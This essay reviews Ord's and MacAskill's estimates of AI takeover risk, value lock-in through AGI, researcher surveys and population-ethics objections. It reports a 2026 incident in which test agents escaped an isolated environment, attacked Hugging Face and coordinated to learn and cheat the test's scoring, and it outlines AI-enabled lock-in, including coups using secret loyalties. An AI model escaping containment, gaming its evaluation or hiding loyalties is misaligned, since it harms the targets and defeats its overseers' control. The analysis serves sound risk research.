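Fodor doubted that AI researchers are good at predicting AI. He argued that their predecessors had promised far too much in the 1950s and 1960s, and again in the 1980s, and that studying particular computational techniques gives researchers no special knowledge of technological trends or the limits of human ability. He thought the gap between 2061 and 2138 suggested that their opinions are unstable. He also thought that deep learning generalised poorly and needed too much data to lead to AGI without substantially new ideas. The commenter answered that not knowing when AGI will come is no reason to think the risk is low. Fodor's doubts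 do not affect his result, since he gives AGI the same even odds as Ord. The commenter also bet in 2020 that, within five years, related techniques would work well on problems with no clear measure of success, and in 2023 cited ChatGPT as proof.

Fodor argued that intelligence alone does not bring control. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. The three conquerors Ord cited were not the greatest minds of their generation, and they mostly took over existing governments and armies. A machine without a body would struggle to inspire the loyalty or fear that they did, and any people it used might turn on it.

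Fodor's historical point is a good one, but he draws too much comfort from it. As the commenter noted, people can deal with one another perfectly well through a laptop screen. If cooperation or charm matters more than intelligence, the question is whether machines could surpass people at those. Machines can already cooperate in large numbers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat it. A break-in at one company is very far from control of the world, but this one did involve cooperation on a large scale.

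Fodor had a better case on motive. Ord presents his argument as general, but Fodor noticed that it depends on a machine that maximises a fixed reward. People often settle for what is good enough, or act from habit, and machines might do the same. Fodor also expected researchers to copy a human brain in software before they built AGI in other ways, and thought people could teach such a copy good values much as they teach children. Language models have since become the main route to AGI, so this alternative now looks less relevant.

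The commenter accepted the criticism of Ord's version and preferred one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's version holds that AI researchers have long tried to build machines that optimise whatever objective people give them. If they fully succeeded, a slightly wrong objective would be disastrous, so the field has to change its aim. A second commenter objected that the field has no single aim and that real training falls far short of perfect optimisation, so reasoning about a perfect optimiser may not tell us much about actual systems. This commenter was also worried about AI, but said that nothing then online made a satisfactory case that AGI would be dangerous. Some people who took the risk seriously in 2020 were therefore also unconvinced by Ord's few pages on the subject.

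Fodor's last condition is the weakest part of his estimate. He argued that a ruling AI might change its values over time, as people do, so its control need not be permanent. But he gives extinction and permanent control a combined 10 per cent chance, after assuming that the AI has both the power and the motive to dominate humanity. Extinction would be permanent even if the AI's values later changed. Any survivors would depend on a change in its values that they could not bring about, and that the commenter considered less than 1 per cent likely.

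The conditions also depend on each other. A machine with no wish for power is unlikely to gain much of it, so if one has gained enough to dominate humanity, the chance that it has a motive must be well above 10 per cent. Raising that chance to 50 per cent and the chance of permanence to 99 per cent lifts Fodor's result to about 2.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.99), fifty times his original figure. The commenter thought it more realistic to imagine many AI systems seizing power together than one acting alone. Treating power and motive as one condition with a 10 per cent chance gave 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 8 per cent.

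Fodor's figure therefore looks much too low, but that doesn't show that Ord's is right. If a takeover would almost certainly be permanent, Ord's one in five requires about a 20 per cent chance that AI has both the power and the motive to take over, such as 45 per cent for each. The book gives reasons to take both seriously, but no calculation that leads to numbers that high.

### Ord's later statements

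In his 2024 talk, Ord conceded much of the point about motive. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were reinforcement-learning agents such as AlphaGo, which learned to defeat an opponent whatever that opponent did. Language models, which produce text and are not inherently agents, had since replaced them, so the threat scenario he had emphasised "doesn't directly apply".

Ord saw other advantages in the shift from game-playing systems to language models. Game-playing systems had no information about human values, whereas language models had trained on about a trillion words, including novels that describe what people do and how others judge them. AI now had plenty of information about human values, and the difficulty was to make it be guided by them. Ord also thought that models trained on human writing might level off near human ability instead of quickly surpassing it. Developers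 might be able to build a safe AGI that was not an agent and use it to help control more dangerous systems, or governments might outlaw advanced agents altogether.

But he expected people to turn language models into powerful agents, as companies have since done. He also worried about competition. Training the models takes so much computing power that the once cautious and rather academic AGI laboratories had come to depend on large corporations, which wanted products quickly. In 2023 the race spread to the largest companies on Earth. Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened a journalist with revenge, and Google merged its two AI laboratories to compete. Ord feared that such companies would press for riskier releases and make it harder for a laboratory to stop if it thought its system was too dangerous. He weighed this against the rapid growth of government interest and, on balance, kept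 his estimate at one in ten.

By the time Wiblin (2026) interviewed him on 2 July 2026, Ord had become a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. He said the best short answer to when transformative AI would arrive was "We don't know", but he gave 2038 as his median date. He defines transformative AI as systems that are capable of taking over the world and have at least doubled the pace of scientific progress. He thought it unlikely to arrive within nine months but could not rule it out.

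This date is hard to reconcile with the old calculation. Even odds by 2038 imply much better than even odds by 2120, and transformative AI is at least as demanding a standard as the one used for the original estimate of one in two. If the chance of such AI within the century is now 90 per cent and the chance of losing control is still one in five, the risk is 18 per cent. For the risk to stay at 10 per cent, the chance of losing control would have to fall to about 11 per cent. Ord may believe that it has fallen, perhaps partly because of the advantages he saw in language models, but his published numbers don't show whether he does.

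In other respects he was less alarmed than many of his colleagues. He thought it credible that AI systems improving their successors could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway increase in machine ability, but that this probably would not happen. Even a temporary acceleration, he thought, would add to the danger. He suggested that an extremely intelligent system fresh from a data centre might be like a brilliant new graduate, who still needs years of experience to run a large company.

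His policy views had nevertheless become stronger. He favoured a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because humanity had not established that it would be safe or that anyone had the legitimacy to create it. He preferred this to a pause, which ends by default, because a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling case for lifting it. Ord said that many of the people who think the United States and China could never verify such an agreement had spent less than a day on the problem. During the Cold War, the superpowers found that they could prove they had destroyed bombers by sawing them in half on the runway and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes would see them.

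### What researchers say now

AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 per cent. This matches Ord's figure, though the survey's question is broader. The mean rose much less, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. Across the three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

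The expected dates also changed. The year by which machines were expected to have an even chance of being able to do every task was now 2042. For all occupations it was 2098, compared with 2138 in Ord's footnote, so both wordings of the question now imply at least an even chance within the century he considers.

These surveys have obvious weaknesses. In 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580. If worried researchers were more willing to reply, the results would overstate the concern. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, though, because these companies publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. Several current and former staff have given higher estimates than Ord's. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI above 10 per cent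 within a decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half in an interview that SMARTmania describes. The organisers of that interview series admit their sample is not representative.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised how the 2023 round framed the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group assigned researchers at random to different versions, including one limited to the next hundred years, and that every version produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent in 2023. This shows that the result does not depend on one phrase, but not what researchers would say if nobody had brought up extinction. Portfolio reports that when a different survey let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their own main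 concern, only 3 per cent chose existential risk. The two findings are compatible, since a person can give catastrophe a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something that seems more likely or closer. In the 2024 survey itself, 83 per cent of researchers thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

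## What We Owe the Future on artificial intelligence

Ord's argument about AI concerns machines that escape human control. MacAskill also takes that danger seriously, but he says it is only a small part of *What We Owe the Future*. He first discusses machines that obey their controllers, who might use them to keep one set of values in force for millions of years. He approaches this danger through history, using a test meant to identify the events that matter most in the long run.

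### Significance, persistence and contingency

The test has three parts. Significance is how much better or worse a state of affairs makes the world, on average, while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much of that time depends on the event that brought it about. MacAskill multiplies the three, so even an event with good and lasting effects counts for little if something else would soon have had the same effects.

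*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines its three terms exactly. Let T be how long the state of affairs lasts if the event happens, and V the total value it contributes. Let ΔT and ΔV be the differences the event makes to T and V. Then significance is ΔV/ΔT, persistence is T, and contingency is ΔT/T. Their product is ΔV, the value the event adds.

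MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which a state of affairs would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have existed in the second and third periods anyway, and the event adds the first and fourth. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. Multiplying these gives 9, the same as adding 1 and 8. The formula saves no work here, but they recommend it for cases where nobody can do the sum directly. Events may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, so even rough estimates of the three factors can be informative. For uncertain cases, they replace V and T with their expected values. They offer the test as a heuristic and don't claim it is definitive.

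MacAskill's main historical example is the abolition of slavery, which he ranks among the most important moral changes ever. Its significance is clear, so the interesting question is its contingency, meaning how much it depended on the people who campaigned for it. If, for illustration, abolition lasts 10,000 years and would have come a century later without campaigners, its contingency is 1 per cent. If there was instead an even chance that it would never have come without them, its contingency is at least 50 per cent, and their long-run achievement was about fifty times greater.

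In an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that historians have largely abandoned the idea that economics made abolition inevitable and now see it mainly as a cultural change. Organised campaigns against slavery hardly occurred outside Britain. The Netherlands was arguably the first modern economy, and the Industrial Revolution could have started there, yet Dutch petitions against slavery attracted almost no signatures. MacAskill concluded that nobody should be very confident that a society with today's technology would have banned slavery.

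A rival view is that abolition was part of a broad movement towards liberalism and free markets, and so was likely to happen eventually. MacAskill replied that the movement may have been avoidable. He guessed that China or some other country would have reached modern technology without this movement, perhaps a little later and with very different morals. This is speculation, since there has been only one Industrial Revolution to learn from. But the Dutch case shows that a rich trading nation could feel little pressure to free slaves.

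MacAskill gave other examples of contingent values. Most of the world's vegetarians live in India, where the practice goes back thousands of years, and he wondered whether factory farming would seem unthinkable today if India had industrialised first. Monogamy spread largely because European powers exported it and other countries imitated them, although it can look as if cultures converged on it. By contrast, he found almost no convincing examples of lasting lock-in among technologies. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which is supposedly worse than the Dvorak layout, but the claim that Dvorak is better came from Dvorak himself. Even if it were better, someone who expected to type for a million years would take the trouble to switch.

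These examples support the claim that values are contingent, but they weaken the claim that values persist. If a culture's values depend on accidents, later accidents can change them again, and abolition has lasted less than two centuries in most countries. For present choices to matter over millions of years, something has to stop values from changing, and MacAskill thought AGI could do this.

### How AGI could lock in values

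Past rulers who wanted their values to last faced two obstacles: they died, and they depended on officials and heirs with aims of their own. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed treatment of the subject and explains how AGI could remove both obstacles. It assumes AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a particular human, but does not assume superintelligence.

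The first step is to preserve the values. A written constitution contains little information, and later generations have to interpret it. People could instead store an entire artificial mind, or a software copy of a human one, and ask for its judgment on situations its makers never foresaw. Digital error correction would make copying errors extremely unlikely even over billions of years, and copies kept in many places would survive any local accident.

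The next step is to keep an institution loyal to those values. AI systems could do all its work, and their designers could first test them in many simulated situations. But a system has to keep learning, and learning may change its values. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AGI's might be too. The institution could start up an unaltered copy of the original mind for each important decision, or take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. As a last resort, it could forbid any line of philosophical thought that might change its values.

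Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It could then watch other people closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction or leaving to settle another planet. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. The main threats to its survival would be a more powerful alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical disaster affecting the whole universe.

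The argument about copying is the strongest of these, since computers already copy data almost perfectly. The argument about enemies is weaker, because it starts with an institution that has no rivals and doesn't show that one is likely to arise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say they are arguing for feasibility, not likelihood. In their main scenario, most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution. Later writers have looked for less cooperative routes. *Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of how lock-in might come about, includes coups carried out with AI, for example by someone who has built a secret loyalty into systems that other people trust.

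On MacAskill's test, AGI would give moral changes the persistence that earlier ones lacked. Contingency would also be high if the outcome depended on who controlled the first AGI systems and what they happened to believe. Significance would be the difference between, for example, a flourishing society and a permanent dictatorship.

MacAskill illustrates this with ancient Rome. If the Romans had developed AGI and kept it safely under human control, he would still have worried, because they kept slaves, enjoyed watching people kill each other and thought the idea of women's rights absurd. Nero or Caligula could have made those values permanent. MacAskill thinks people today are better than the Romans but still far from the best moral views. He gives the example of digital minds. AI systems are legally property, and if some of them become conscious and the law does not change, most future beings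 could be slaves.

He also presented the case against his own view. If there are moral truths, people may discover them as reliably as they discover facts about chemistry. Better factual knowledge would remove some excuses for cruelty. And in a very rich society, selfish people might not mind making concessions to altruists. Someone who wanted vast monuments to himself could agree to make the workers who built them happy, because it would cost him almost nothing. Very few people want suffering for its own sake, so such compromises would tend to improve things.

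MacAskill gave the hope of convergence much less weight than some other longtermists do. He knew of no one who had gained power and then hired advisers to find out whether his ideology was mistaken, but he knew of many who had tried to entrench theirs. This point is fair about dictators but less fair about liberal democracies, whose voters do change their minds. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill denied that moral progress is a random walk but maintained that the world could have lost abolition, feminism and democracy.

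### Takeover and the 3 per cent estimate

Deliberate lock-in requires developers to succeed at alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals they intend. If they fail and keep building more capable systems, the AI may take control itself. Progress on alignment therefore lowers the risk of AI takeover but makes deliberate lock-in easier.

MacAskill classes AI takeover as a trajectory change rather than extinction because, he argues, even if the machines killed everyone, they would go on to build their own civilisation. Takeover would therefore affect "which civilisation continues". He considers it an open question how good or bad the machines' civilisation would be.

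In an endnote to the book's second chapter, MacAskill puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3 per cent. He repeated the figure to 80,000 Hours in August 2022, adding that there was about an even chance that a takeover would involve killing people and not just disempowering them. He contrasted the resulting 1.5 per cent chance of a takeover that kills people with his own chance of dying of cancer, about 20 per cent.

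MacAskill's estimate of 3 per cent is less than a third of Ord's 1 in 10, although it is higher than the 1 per cent MacAskill had given around 2020 for all existential risks together. Ord's estimate covers the hundred years to 2120, while MacAskill's stops at 2100, but the twenty extra years can't explain most of the gap.

In *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), Eli Lifland, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, examined the endnote, where MacAskill also gives a 30 per cent chance that economic growth will become faster than exponential. Lifland attributed nearly all of this chance to transformative AI and added the 3 per cent for takeover, which implies about a one-in-three chance of such AI by 2100. In the table below, the middle column is the last column divided by the first, except for Ord, who states the figure directly.

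| | Transformative AI or AGI arrives | AI takes control, if it arrives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | about 33% | about 9% | 3% |
| Ord | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Samotsvety | 81% | about 31% | 25% |
| Lifland | 80% | about 44% | 35% |

MacAskill's probability that the technology arrives is about a third lower than Ord's, and his probability that people then lose control is about half of Ord's. The comparison is rough because their definitions differ.

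Lifland reached 35 per cent by adapting a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who splits the risk into six conditions. Lifland estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold. He gave an 80 per cent chance that developers can build capable AI that plans ahead, 85 per cent that they will have strong incentives to do so, and 75 per cent that making such systems safe will be much harder than making them look safe enough to use. He gave a 90 per cent chance that some of these systems will cause more than a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, 80 per cent that they will permanently disempower humanity, and 95 per cent that this will be an existential catastrophe. Lifland described the figures as rough and said that further thought might lead him to anything between 10 and 90 per cent. Carlsmith's own estimate, which covered only the years to 2070, was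 originally 5 per cent and had risen above 10 per cent by May 2022.

Lifland and MacAskill also disagree about what an AI takeover would mean. Lifland thought it at least 95 per cent likely that a civilisation run by misaligned AI would be bad, because most goals such an AI might have would produce almost nothing that people value. If he is right, MacAskill's distinction between takeover and extinction makes little practical difference. MacAskill is right that the machines' civilisation could have moral value of its own, but that is no reason to expect that it would.

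### Reasons for optimism, and a complaint

In an online discussion on the day the book came out in the United States, a reader asked MacAskill why he seemed fairly optimistic. He expected AI itself, for instance language models, to help a lot with safety research. He thought that societies are very cautious about new technology and that governments are happy to slow it down. He was also comparatively sceptical that AGI would arrive very soon, or that machines would surpass human ability almost overnight, though he acknowledged that both were possible and that much of the risk lay in those scenarios. If progress was more gradual, he expected people to see the danger coming and to mount a major response as AGI approached. He was also unconvinced by the arguments that alignment is extremely hard.

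MacAskill's doubts about very early AGI went back to 2017, when people he respected gave even odds of human-level AI within five years. He looked into their arguments and was unconvinced, and by the time of the August 2022 interview the five years had passed without it. This reasonably counted against those forecasters, but it was much weaker evidence about the following eighty years, and the one-in-three chance covers the whole century. Lifland cited a forecasting method that gives a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100, even though it assumes developers would need as much computation as evolution used in all the animals that have ever lived.

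Lifland shared the hope that AI would help with alignment and called it his biggest, but he did not know how much it would help. On how cautious society would be, he was impressed by a comment from Nate Soares, who runs an AI safety institute and expected governments to handle AI about as competently as they had handled Covid-19.

The estimate also affects the book's advice. MacAskill put the chance that economic growth would stagnate this century at 35 per cent, making it the most likely outcome in his view. Faster AI development could prevent stagnation, so he could not say whether speeding it up would be good or bad. Lifland put the chance of stagnation at 5 per cent and thought speeding up AI was bad.

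Lifland complained more broadly that readers could finish the book without learning what longtermists consider most urgent. MacAskill put his estimates for AI in an endnote, and Lifland at first missed the implied date for transformative AI. He predicted that about a quarter of people who came to effective altruism through the book would feel deceived when they found that many members considered AI far more important than everything else. Another member of the movement later called the book "really quite confused about AI Risk".

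MacAskill had already answered part of this in the launch-day discussion. He agreed that the book mostly left out which of its recommendations matter most. He said he wrote the early chapters to persuade people who thought it crazy that anyone could improve the long-term future. Ranking the priorities "would take another few books", including one on the size of the AI risk alone, and the ranking would date more quickly. He said he would have written a lot more about AI for an audience of effective altruists. He later praised Lifland's review as constructive criticism but said he was too busy to respond in full.

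MacAskill explains in his reply why there is no ranking, but not why readers should have to search the endnotes for his view of a risk he considered so important. In another comment from the same period, he included himself among those who believe that the large majority of existential risk comes from AI. In the endnote, he writes that most of the risk comes from scenarios involving a hot or cold war between great powers. The two statements are compatible, because he thinks rivalry makes countries reckless with dangerous technology, including AI, but a reader who found only the endnote could easily miss the connection.

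### The 2022 expectations four years on

AI has advanced much faster than a one-in-three chance over the rest of the century would suggest. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 it was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Success at such tasks does not show that a system could run an economy or overpower a government. But one in three now looks too low, especially as the latest AI Impacts survey gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2042.

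MacAskill's expectation of a cautious response has proved more accurate, though companies have provided more of the caution than governments. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it recounts in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It halted more training in September, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that, after internal safety tests, it had shelved a model due for release in October. These pauses mostly came after the agents had already done something dangerous. Competition has also weakened earlier commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

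Governments have been less eager to slow AI down than MacAskill expected. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI. The major response that MacAskill predicted has begun, but it still depends heavily on the goodwill of competing companies.

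His hope that AI would help with safety is harder to assess, because the same skills speed up the development of more powerful AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Whether Claude's work makes the world safer depends on how much of it goes into safety and whether people can check it.

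MacAskill's work has focused more on AI as the technology has advanced. He left Oxford in 2024 and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He describes his subject as "AGI preparedness", by which he means the problems that very rapid AI-driven change would create and how people should prepare for them. He develops the idea in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and has argued that the world should get ready for a century's worth of change within a decade. He mentioned that possibility in 2022, but as one concern among many.

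MacAskill has also kept the book's interest in the quality of the future. In the endnote that contains the 3 per cent figure, he wrote that the expected value of civilisation's survival is less than 1 per cent of the best that people could feasibly achieve. Ord, by contrast, thinks there is about an even chance of coming close to the best if humanity gets through the next few centuries. MacAskill (2025) returns to this disagreement in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that asks how to make a surviving civilisation truly great. He describes the usual approach as avoiding "roughly zero-value futures", such as extinction and takeover by misaligned AI. He thus treats takeover as much more like extinction than he did in the book, which brings him closer to Lifland's view.

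MacAskill's Roman example raised the still-open question of how people could live fairly alongside trillions of conscious AI systems if those systems should not remain property. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he complained that nobody had offered even a vision of such a society, and said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like."

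## The moral case for future people and the philosophers' objections

The arguments about AI in both books assume that people alive today should care what happens to people centuries from now. MacAskill defends this assumption with three premises: that future people count, that they may be very numerous, and that people alive today can improve their lives. He calls these premises simple and not particularly controversial, but thinks taking them seriously "amounts to a moral revolution". Several reviewers doubted that such modest premises could support such a large conclusion.

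### What follows from the three premises

For the first premise, MacAskill adapts an example from Derek Parfit. A hiker drops a glass bottle, and if he leaves the pieces on the trail, a child will later cut herself on them. It doesn't matter whether this happens next week or in a hundred years, because the child is hurt just as badly. For the second premise, MacAskill imagines that humanity stays at its present size for another 500 million years, which would mean about 50 quadrillion future people. He fills five pages with little human figures, each standing for 10 billion people. In *Book Review*, a long essay on his blog, Scott Alexander jokingly called him a coward for stopping at five, since the full picture would take 20,000 pages. MacAskill supports the third premise with the history of abolition and the prospect of value lock-in.

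In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, Michael Plant (2023) objected that the conclusion does not follow. Philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, but nobody would infer that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. The same argument would work for almost any group, which would make nearly everything a key priority.

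Plant is right about the logic. The second premise does distinguish future people from philosophers, because there could be far more future people, but numbers alone don't show that time or money spent on them does more good. The argument also needs a comparison with other uses of the money. Greaves and MacAskill attempted one in their academic paper, and claimed that even strong longtermism follows from a much wider range of moral views than utilitarianism. The popular book has no such comparison. When MacAskill introduced the book online, he described longtermism as the idea that "we should be doing much more" to protect future generations. That claim is easier to defend because it requires only that people do too little now.

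Much of MacAskill's advice does not depend on whether it is good to create people. Suppose that 10 billion people will be alive in the year 2500 whatever anyone does today. Storing nuclear waste safely, limiting climate change and preventing a permanent dictatorship would all affect how well those people live. Preventing a plague that kills everyone is also easy to justify, because it would save the 8 billion people alive now. MacAskill needs population ethics when he counts the people who would never be born among the losses from extinction, and when he hopes that "future civilization will be big". He acknowledges this, writing that population ethics is crucial for longtermism because it greatly affects how we should judge the end of civilisation.

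Kieran Setiya (2022) illustrates how much depends on whether those missing people count in *The New Moral Mathematics*, his review of the book for the *Boston Review*. If humanity lasts another million years at a tenth of its present size, 8 trillion more people will live. Suppose someone can either save a million lives today or reduce the probability of extinction by one in a million. Reducing the risk saves 8 million lives in expectation if all 8 trillion people count, which makes it eight times better than saving the million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, it saves 8,000, and saving the million is 125 times better.

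### Hypothetical people

Plant also disputed the first premise. People on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas most people of the far future are hypothetical because their existence depends on our choices. Plant accepts that someone who definitely will exist should count like anyone alive now. But he asks how we could benefit or harm a person who might never exist, any more than we could harm James Bond. He thinks the accurate premise would have been "hypothetical people count", and that readers might have been sceptical of it.

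Alexander repeats a story that mocks this kind of doubt. The man who left the glass on the trail comes back ten years later, sees a child cut herself on it and, horrified, asks how old she is. When he hears that she is eight, he is relieved, because she did not exist when he dropped the bottle. The story counts against the view that only people alive now matter. But Plant can reply that the girl would have been born whether or not the man picked up the glass, so she was never hypothetical in Plant's sense.

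Large policies are harder for him. They change who meets whom and when couples conceive, and so, after a few centuries, who exists. In Plant's example, Bob will live if we adopt a policy and Angela will live if we don't. Neither choice is better *for* either of them, because existing is not better for a person than never existing. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Plant concludes that MacAskill's third premise seems false, because we can't improve the lives of far-future people, only replace some people with others.

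This conclusion is hard to accept. If Angela would be ill for most of her life and Bob would be healthy, most people would prefer the policy that leads to Bob's existence, even though it benefits nobody in particular. They are judging which world is better, and the third premise requires only that kind of judgement. Because both populations are the same size, this preference doesn't settle whether adding a happy person makes the world better.

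### Ord's several grounds

According to The New York Review of Books, Ord as a younger man sometimes took comfort in the thought that the destruction of humanity might be no loss, since people who are never born cannot suffer. By the time he wrote *The Precipice*, he thought that safeguarding humanity's future "could well be our most important duty". He gave several reasons, so that a reader who rejected one might accept another.

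One reason Ord gives for preventing an existential catastrophe is that the people alive at the time would suffer and die. Another is the loss of humanity's future, including trillions of good lives and things such as art and discovery that may be valuable in themselves. Thousands of generations also made sacrifices to build the knowledge and wealth people now enjoy, and Ord argues that since we cannot repay them, we might owe it to them to pass on what they left. He adds that humanity as a whole can be prudent or reckless, as a person can, and that we may be the only beings in the universe able to understand it.

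If everyone alive decided to have no more children and lived out a comfortable old age, the first of these reasons would hardly apply, but the debt to earlier generations still would. *The New York Review of Books* complained that Ord does not fully explain why humanity's disappearance should matter to the living, or why they should make sacrifices for people who would not otherwise exist. This is only partly fair, since gratitude for what they inherited can give living people a reason to care. But only Ord's reason about future lives grows stronger with the number of those lives. A debt to our ancestors might justify spending far more on safety than we do, but it would not obviously justify letting a million people die to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million.

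Ord's position is more vulnerable to the procreation asymmetry. Many people think it would be wrong to have a child who would live in constant agony, but that nobody has a duty to have a child who would be happy. If miserable lives make the world worse and happy ones don't make it better, a long future contains a great deal of harm and only goods such as art and knowledge to offset it, so a painless extinction might be welcome.

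Ord gives two answers to the asymmetry. The first is that our descendants might be able to relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe. The second is that the asymmetry could be mistaken, so humanity should keep its options open, since people who became convinced of it later could still choose to stop having children. The second answer is stronger, but it assumes that survivors will be free to make that choice, and under a permanent tyranny they might not be. Anyone who takes the asymmetry seriously therefore has more reason to fear a lasting dystopia than extinction, which would change which AI dangers deserve the most attention.

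### The intuition of neutrality

MacAskill argues that the intuition of neutrality, the idea that creating happy people has no value in itself, is false. The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the idea its best-known slogan in 1973, that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

Katie Steele's *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022) uses three small worlds to illustrate the case against the view that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. World A has two people, with well-being of 2 and 3. World B adds a third person at 4, and world C adds the same person at 5. On this view, B and C are each as good as A, so they must be equally good. But they can't be, because C is better than B for the third person and the same for everyone else.

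MacAskill's own version, as Alexander retells it, begins with a medical condition so painful that it would be wrong to have a child who suffered from it. The argument then considers milder and milder forms of the condition until having the child is neither good nor bad. A healthy child would be better off than this one, so having a healthy child must be better than having none. MacAskill also appeals to intuition by imagining happy children he knows going on to live rewarding lives, and he judges that the world is at least a little better for their existence. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that "existence" is ambiguous here. The children are already alive, so a reader may be thinking of what they would lose by dying rather than whether it was good to create them.

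Setiya answered the main argument. He wrote that neutrality means having a child and not having one are on a par, so that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A career as a philosopher may be on a par with a career as a poet, but being a philosopher is still better at a higher salary than at a lower one. In the same way, B and C can each be on a par with A while C is better than B.

Setiya's answer defeats the simple form of the argument. It also blocks the medical version, because having the child may be neither better nor worse across a whole range of conditions, rather than at a single point. One online commenter accused him of abandoning transitivity, the principle that if X is as good as Y and Y is as good as Z, then X is as good as Z. But even one of Setiya's critics, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, pointed out in the discussion of *Puzzles for Everyone* that parity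 is not supposed to be transitive.

### What neutrality costs

Steele's objection to Setiya is more fundamental. It starts from the philosopher John Broome's argument that neutrality is "greedy", because adding people can cancel out gains and losses that have nothing to do with them. Four more worlds illustrate the argument.

| World | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
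| D | 3 | 4 | never born |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | never born |

Neutrality makes E neither better nor worse than D, and F neither better nor worse than G. F is better than E, since it has more total well-being and shares it more equally. E ought to be better than G, because the second person is better off in E and a third person has a life worth living. But if E were better than G, then F would be too, which contradicts neutrality. So E can't be better than G, despite the second person's gain. By similar reasoning, F can't be worse than D, even though the second person is worse off in F and the only compensation is that somebody else has been born.

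Broome applied this to climate change. Global warming will probably make the number of people who live much larger or much smaller. If that change is neutral, he argued, it will cancel out the harm, and we would have to say that global warming is probably not bad. Few people who find neutrality attractive would welcome that conclusion.

Steele applied the same reasoning to Setiya's main example, Parfit's comparison of peace, the death of 99 per cent of humanity, and extinction. Setiya thinks many people see a bigger gap between the first two than between the last two, and that they are right. Neutrality removes the enormous gap between the last two, but it also casts doubt on the judgement that peace is better than extinction. If everyone alive today died but trillions of people were somehow born later, each a little happier than they would have been under peace, neutrality implies that this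 would be no better than extinction. Anyone who adds up well-being will rank this outcome above peace, because small gains to trillions of people outweigh the loss of 8 billion lives. Peace then can't be better than extinction either, since it ranks below an outcome that is no better than extinction.

Setiya could refuse to add up well-being in this way, but he would then need another account of how to weigh the interests of the living against those of people who come later. That account, rather than neutrality, would be his answer to longtermism. Steele concludes only that neutrality offers no easy escape from longtermism, not that every form of it fails. She suggests arguing instead about whether ordinary choices have such large effects on the far future.

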